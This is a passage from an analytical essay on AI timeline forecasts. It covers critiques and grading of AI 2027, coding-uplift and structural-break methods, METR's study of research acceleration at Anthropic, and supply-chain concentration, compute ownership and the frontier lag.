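titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and it did so badly. In earlier years the research multiplier fell below one, as if help from AI had slowed researchers down. This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to increase only the part of the multiplier above one, but the code increased the whole of it. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research on algorithms was therefore 3.1 times as fast as without AI instead of 1.9 times. Correcting the bug moved the median nine months later. It also made the version with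 shrinking doublings fit METR's past data much better, though the authors call this largely luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

Together, the corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

titotal's broader complaint was that many curves fit the data. He fitted two with three adjustable numbers each, and they matched METR's results about equally well. By 2030 one had reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this point, but not with titotal's conclusion that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, it argued, has to assume something about when AI will transform the job market, and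 a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance but says he demands too close a match with past data.

Both sides have a point. The model's precise dates were misleading about how much anyone knew. But titotal could find a nine-month error only because the model's code was public, and a forecast based on intuition can't be checked that way.

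### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* also made predictions for 2025 and 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged within categories, because seven of its 15 predictions were about compute. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

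The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company didn't get to the $500 billion valuation forecast for June until October. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, while OpenBrain's rivals in the scenario were three to nine months behind.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the AI 2027 scenario had scores rising from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score the AI Futures Project counted was 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment from that autumn, called a score of 82 per cent in late September "remarkably close" to the target. It compared levels, while the AI Futures Project measured improvement since the forecast, which is a harder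 test when the starting level is already high.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve represents it. METR's 80 per cent horizon grew at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 66 per cent of the pace shown by the curve on the scenario's website. The group had drawn that curve separately, and a coding error made it rise too steeply in 2025. Because it was the most widely shared chart, people who relied on it would have underestimated the model's accuracy.

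If the pace stayed at 65 per cent of the scenario's, the year of rapid progress to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly by then, and adjusting for this moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The first calculation brings back a constant-rate assumption, because it has reality staying behind a scenario in which everything accelerates by the same proportion throughout.

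In its next grading, in mid-2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. According to the group, 75 per cent would mean an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and 60 per cent would mean early 2028. An automated coder is slightly less capable than a superhuman coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The scenario was less accurate on politics than on technology. In the scenario, China's government was consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found no sign that this had happened.

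The forecasts behind AI 2027 have moved in both directions, getting later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's forecasts became slightly earlier again in the mid-2026 update. Their co-author Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. Kokotajlo has moved his date by more than a year in a single quarter, so the exact month is not very important.

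### Replacing the time horizon

By mid-2026 the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. It admitted that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

In the simple version of this method, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

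A sensitivity analysis of this method gives a very different result from the one for time horizons. Raising the uplift required for an automated coder from 20 to 32 would lengthen the wait by less than four months, but changing the estimate of today's uplift can shift it by years. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would cut the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR study, would make it 44 months. The new method makes the target easier to define, but it also makes the forecast depend on today's uplift, which people mostly estimate by asking programmers.

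The group also added a method based on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift estimates. All three methods also use the same compute projections, so an error in those would move every date in the same direction.

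The mid-2026 update also made its dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had not made clear whether they allowed for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, so the condition has already partly failed. If an automated coder arrives late, the forecasters and their critics will have to work out how much of the delay came from pauses before they can tell whether the forecast was wrong.

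## Whether progress changed speed in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed it predict that progress will accelerate as AI does more of the research behind new models. By late 2026 there were enough measurements to check whether this had begun. Epoch AI found a speed-up across the industry that began in 2024, and METR found another at Anthropic that began in late 2025.

People arguing about these results often conflate three claims: that the slope of the trend changed, that AI's help with research caused the change, and that the slope will keep changing. The evidence that the slope changed is fairly good. The evidence that AI caused it is weaker, and a year of data can't show much about whether the slope will keep changing.

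### Testing for a structural break

A structural break is a date at which the rate or level of a trend changes by more than noise explains. To test for one at a known date, a forecaster fits one straight line to the whole series, then fits separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have twice as many adjustable numbers. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks whether the improvement is larger than luck would normally produce. It calculates

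F = [(E₁ − E₂) / 2] / [E₂ / (n − 4)]

where E₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, E₂ is the sum around the two lines together, and n is the number of data points. The 2 is the number of extra values that the second line needs, and the 4 is the number that both lines use. A large F is evidence of a break.

Suppose a forecaster has scores for 12 models, and splitting the trend line in two cuts the squared error from 60 to 30. Then F is 15/3.75 = 4.0. The usual threshold for 12 points is about 4.5, so even this large improvement could be luck. With 24 models and the same squared errors, F would be 10 and the threshold about 3.5, so the break would be hard to dismiss as luck.

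Those thresholds apply only if the forecaster chose the date before looking at the data, for example because developers introduced a new training method then. Often, though, someone notices a bend in a chart and tests for a break there. Testing ten dates, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would give a 40 per cent chance of at least one if the tests were independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore use a stricter threshold when they search for the date with the strongest evidence of a break. That threshold can be about twice the ordinary one.

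False breaks in a trend are especially easy to find in AI data. Only a few dozen models have ever set records, and a company's latest models often share the same base, so they tend to be unusually good or bad together.

A single jump can also look like a change of speed. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, plus a one-time jump of six points halfway through the last year. A line fitted to models released at even intervals during that year would rise by about 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate, even though the index rose at 15 points a year both before and after the jump.

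Another limitation of the Chow test is that two lines also fit better than one when a trend bends gradually. To tell a sudden break from steady acceleration, the forecaster has to fit several kinds of curve and see which best predicts data not used in the fitting.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used series for such tests is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark with a formula of this kind:

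expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

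The ECI has no natural unit, but among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. A rise of 15 points a year therefore corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. Linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about eight.

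Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tested this more thoroughly. The researchers backtested eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, by scoring each on its predictions for the next six months. They did this for the ECI, METR's public time-horizon series and two indexes of their own, one based on mathematics and the other on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

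On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise new rate.

A single trend line fit the WeirdML data best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. But the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change in trend. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

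The researchers also divided the models into reasoning and non-reasoning after they knew how well reasoning models had done. Scoring each curve on later data doesn't fully remove the advantage of hindsight. Still, this is better evidence than a bend someone picked out by eye, because a new training method gives an independent reason to look for a break in 2024 and three measures show one.

### METR's study of Anthropic

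The second speed-up is harder to check because much of the evidence is private. Anthropic invited METR to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

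The team could see internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, surveys and records of how much staff used AI. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

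METR found that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval allows for noise in the scores, but the estimate also depends on which models METR includes and how it fits the lines. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

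The estimate has also risen as Anthropic has added models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, when it released Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 times by adding newer internal models. We would expect this rise if progress were accelerating, but it also shows how much the estimate depends on the last few data points.

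Those points may not be independent either. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, so they may be versions of the same underlying model.

dprkay also tried fitting a jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by a smaller change of slope. This matched the data quite well with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump alone did not. thezvi makes a similar point: someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time step, but the internal models that came after it make that difficult. The slope therefore probably did change, though by less than 1.9 times if Mythos was partly a jump.

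METR's figure of 1.9 also depends on its choice of baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 per cent higher than its rate in those years, the figure falls to about 1.6. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said this could be because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would presumably make 1.9 too high, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

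A general index can also rise quickly when a company fixes a weakness in its models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had long scored worse in mathematics than expected from their general ECI, and that the gap might be closing. While Claude catches up in mathematics, its general ECI can rise faster even if its programming improves no faster than before.

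Other researchers can't settle these questions from the published study. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

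METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had seen both the public and private versions. Anthropic seems unlikely to have dictated METR's conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, and Chan and Huamani report that METR's own team had some disagreements about it.

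### What changed the slope

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would be a little under 40 per cent of Anthropic's present rate of progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI contributes 0.72 of it. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.18 times its old rate.

METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the change. It also found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the speed of progress, but the surveys are weak evidence. In informal polls on Slack, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the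 same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but the company's overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of the work behind better algorithms, which also requires compute for experiments, and algorithms contribute perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress. With those shares, METR's 0.72 would require AI to make progress on algorithms about 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI.

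Thomas Kwa of METR thinks effects on individual researchers could be that large. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects and so produce only twice as much code, which means an eightfold increase requires some other change too. Kwa infers that researchers' effective output has plausibly more than doubled, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The inference is weaker if much of the extra code has little value and people write it only because it has become easy to produce.

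Anthropic's speed-up seems to have had causes other than help from AI, at least at the beginning. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it made the advances behind Mythos Preview "without significant aid" from the AI models of the time. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but said it couldn't publish the details. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

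One possible explanation is model size. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic would then have made some gains earlier than it otherwise would have, and it couldn't keep increasing model size that quickly. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because a company whose computing power grows steadily can still release a much larger model in one step.

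The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give more weight to inputs in general. According to Ramez Naam's description of their analysis in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but how much is due to AI remains an open question. This explanation works only if inputs grew faster than before, since steady growth would be consistent with the old slope. For example, if an index rises with the logarithm of spending, and spending goes from doubling every year to tripling every year, the slope increases by a factor of log 3/log 2, or about 1.6.

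This conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it appears to, because METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running its own AI agents. Spending on agents could count as an input in one analysis and as help from AI in the other. Separating inputs from help from AI would require Anthropic's budget by category and an estimate of what each category contributes.

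The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's 2024 break was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025, visible even in the public ECI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

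Scores across the industry fit this suggestion. If AI's help had doubled the speed of research everywhere, the best public score should have begun to rise faster in 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. Unreleased models might show a faster trend, as they do at Anthropic.

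Late adoption is a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and it would also explain why the baseline years look slow. It doesn't rule out METR's view that AI has since become the main cause, because the effect of late adoption could have faded while AI's contribution grew. Data on how quickly Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning would help to separate the two effects, but the company withheld detailed information of that kind.

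### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Everyone in this dispute so far relies heavily on benchmarks, but Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks their own researchers give to AI agents. He finds that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80 per cent success rate. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. By this measure, the original *AI 2027* forecast is too high by a factor of more than 100.

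He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so those problems don't explain the gap. Some of it arises because the two measures count hours differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the job could be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting fully for that would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four.

The length of task that agents can complete also depends on the success rate required. In OpenAI's September data, agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably around two hours. "Minutes, not hours" is therefore true only of work that agents can do reliably.

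| Data | What they measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark scores of models from all developers | Growth about 90% faster after April 2024 |
| Anthropic's index | Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Google's task data | Success on researchers' own tasks, by length | 80% success at about 16 and 9 minutes |

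The indexes and the 16-minute figure can both be right, because the indexes measure how fast models improve on tidy tasks and the 16-minute figure measures how well they perform on messy ones. Closing the 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months if real-world horizons doubled every four months.

Naam's more serious criticism is that time horizons on real tasks are growing much more slowly than forecast. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real tasks rose far less than the forecasts implied. But with a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have doubled only once in that period, and a change in the mix of tasks could hide one doubling. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same length, and the measured success rate would then understate their progress. METR's study doesn't refute the criticism either, because METR measured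 progress on well-specified tasks and warned that its index could exaggerate real improvement.

The task data are also compatible with the claim that AI is speeding up research, because an agent that is reliable only on 16-minute tasks can still save time on longer ones if a researcher checks its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time is 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes instead of 180, which is about 1.5 times as fast. The advantage disappears if checking takes much longer, as it might when a failure is hard to spot.

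This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. The task data are much harder to reconcile with forecasts of AI working alone. For example, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that index points still relate to time horizons in the newest models as they did before, and Naam's figures are a good reason not to apply the estimate to ordinary research.

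### Whether the slope will change again

If progress has sped up only once, a forecaster who extends the new rate is still assuming that the rate will stay constant. To predict that progress will keep speeding up, the forecaster needs either a second speedup in the data or a good explanation of what caused the first.

According to METR, AI helps to produce better AI, which then helps more. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, and it considers further acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view. thezvi goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away.

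That step requires AI to contribute much more without human help, and METR found little of this in one of its own experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete. They had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent cost about $2,500 of human work. At that rate, people might have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained 1 and 1.5 per cent. Both are older than the internal models behind Anthropic's latest results, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

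McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering its speed of progress and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

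Another year of scores would test the prediction more directly. The current trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year. If it holds, Anthropic's best model in October 2027 should score about 29 points more than its best in October 2026. If the slope were instead multiplied by 1.9 again at the start of that year, the gain would be about 55 points. The difference is large enough to show up in noisy data, if Anthropic keeps publishing the scores and the benchmarks remain hard enough to measure the gain.

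## Measured concentration of chips, computing power and revenue

AI could be spreading to more companies and countries even if progress has sped up at one company. Forecasts that power will concentrate usually extend a trend in a company's or country's share of chips, computing power or revenue. The forecaster first has to decide what to measure a share of, and for AI that choice can matter more than the curve used to extend the trend.

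### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in percent. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. They lowered this threshold from 2,500 in 2023, so a market with a steady score of 2,000 was reclassified as highly concentrated that year.

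The index doesn't measure who holds each share. If the companies with 50 and 20 per cent swapped places every year, it would stay at 3,800, even though neither could keep its lead. A high score also doesn't prove that a company can raise its prices, because new competitors may be able to enter the market easily.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for the layers of the AI supply chain, from the minerals in chips to the models people use. The data came from official statistics, industry bodies and market researchers, and Akimitsu graded each figure by how directly it was measured.

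| Layer | Shares held by | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | companies | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | companies | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | companies | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | companies | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | companies | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | companies | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
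| Rare-earth processing | countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI processor, packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits. Where a source groups small participants together, Akimitsu leaves out their squared market shares, so each value is a minimum. For packaging, this lowers the value by at most 100 points, because TSMC's rivals together hold only 10 per cent of the market.

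Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises further up the supply chain, towards the raw inputs. Public debate is mostly about the companies that build models, the least concentrated layer. American competition law largely cannot reach the most concentrated layers, because foreign companies and states control them.

Part of this pattern arises because the upper rows compare companies and the lower rows compare countries. In Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives an index by country of about 4,000. The index for 2026 is 5,539, so models may be about as concentrated by country as cobalt mining (5,562), but the 2026 data cover only 23 models. The comparison between companies is sounder, and there packaging and lithography are still several times as concentrated as models or cloud computing.

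The table also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether concentration is increasing. Akimitsu has data over time for seven minerals, mostly from 2020 to 2025. Production became more concentrated for gallium, silicon, rare earths and cobalt, and less concentrated for tungsten, graphite and copper.

The concentration comes mainly from where the metals are processed, rather than from geology. China has about 1 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of its cobalt. Gallium is a by-product of other metals, and if more plants recovered it, the ore already being processed could supply five times present production. China restricted gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and companies in six countries have since announced recovery projects. Anyone who projects China's 99 per cent share of gallium production into the future is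 assuming that these projects will fail. In the meantime, a cut-off in gallium supply could stop chip production, even though gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost.

### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 large AI systems from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The leading government and university systems kept growing, becoming 1.9 times as powerful each year, but the leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year.

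The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues counted machines by location, while Epoch AI counted chips by owner, so the two figures do not show that China's share fell by two thirds within a year. Epoch AI's figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Including the smuggled chips would not change the figure much, since one estimate for 2024 is a little over 100,000, or about half a per cent of the world total. Epoch AI does find, on its own measure, that China's share has declined.

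Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent in late 2025. Another Epoch AI summary gives a rise from about 60 per cent to about two thirds, so the share is uncertain by a few percentage points.

If the five companies keep gaining 8 percentage points every seven quarters, their share will reach 100 per cent by the spring of 2032. A logistic curve through the same two points, which can't pass 100 per cent, gives 90 per cent on that date. Two points are too few to choose between these projections, and neither accounts for the possibility that the companies' customers may invest in their own computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, but both are reportedly interested in making such investments, according to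 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If they do, the five companies' share could fall while the leading AI developers control more computing power.

Chips owned by one company can therefore add to another's computing power. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built a data centre called Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI has since agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. The rented chips count towards SpaceX's total if computing power is measured by owner, but towards Anthropic's if it is measured by user.

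### How far behind the followers are

The frontier lag is how many months a follower's model is behind the best one. Researchers often measure it for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and the difference between the two estimates is too small to call a trend.

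How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill and the date of measurement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score and counts the months between their releases. In June 2026 this gave a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. That is the lag on release day, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

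If the lag stays constant, the followers are not catching up, but a selectively chosen trend can show the lag disappearing. Doubleword's tongue-in-cheek post *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on one benchmark. The line reached zero on 3 December 2026, which would put open models ahead from the next day. When the post repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the results did not agree. Seven weeks before the predicted date, Epoch AI published its estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity.

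A model a few months old may be good enough for many buyers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that recent open models can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. They don't think this was true of DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

The lead among closed models also changes hands. On METR's chart, Anthropic had the longest time horizon early in 2025, OpenAI then overtook it, and Anthropic led again by the end of the year. The group of leading companies changes much less. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, noted that several newcomers had seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023. Two years later, the main players were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two depended on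 larger companies for backing.

### Why models might converge

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with little money will catch up because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper computing (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader.

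They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. No model can get below a certain floor. The excess above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.155), where C is effective compute. If both developers start with an excess loss of 1, then after t years

gap = 3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

The gap peaks at about 0.24 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.10, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. With an older estimate of the scaling exponent, 0.057, the gap widens for nine or ten years before it starts to shrink.

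This result assumes that the follower gets every improvement in algorithms. If the leader kept them all secret and the follower gained only from cheaper computing, the gap after ten years would be 0.58. The forecast that AI will disperse therefore also assumes that current conditions will continue, with methods spreading as freely as they have so far.

The evidence in the paper is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), the best had moved much closer to the overall leader. This helps people who want to use a model rather than train one. But when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They also doubt that their argument holds for reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more.

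A follow-up by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, shows that the conclusion depends on the performance measure. If the measure has a maximum, the two models' scores eventually converge because both approach it. If it has no maximum, the scores converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and time horizons grow much faster than that.

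Suppose a single mistake ruins a task of many steps. If a model has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps.

| | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in accuracy | Follower's horizon | Leader's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 7 steps | 69 steps |
| Later | 1% | 0.01% | 1 point | 69 steps | 6,900 steps |

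The models have converged in accuracy, but the length of task they can complete has diverged. Which measure matters depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. The best programs may keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so nobody needs a better program for that purpose. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, however, even a small advantage is enough to win.

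### The rising cost of entry

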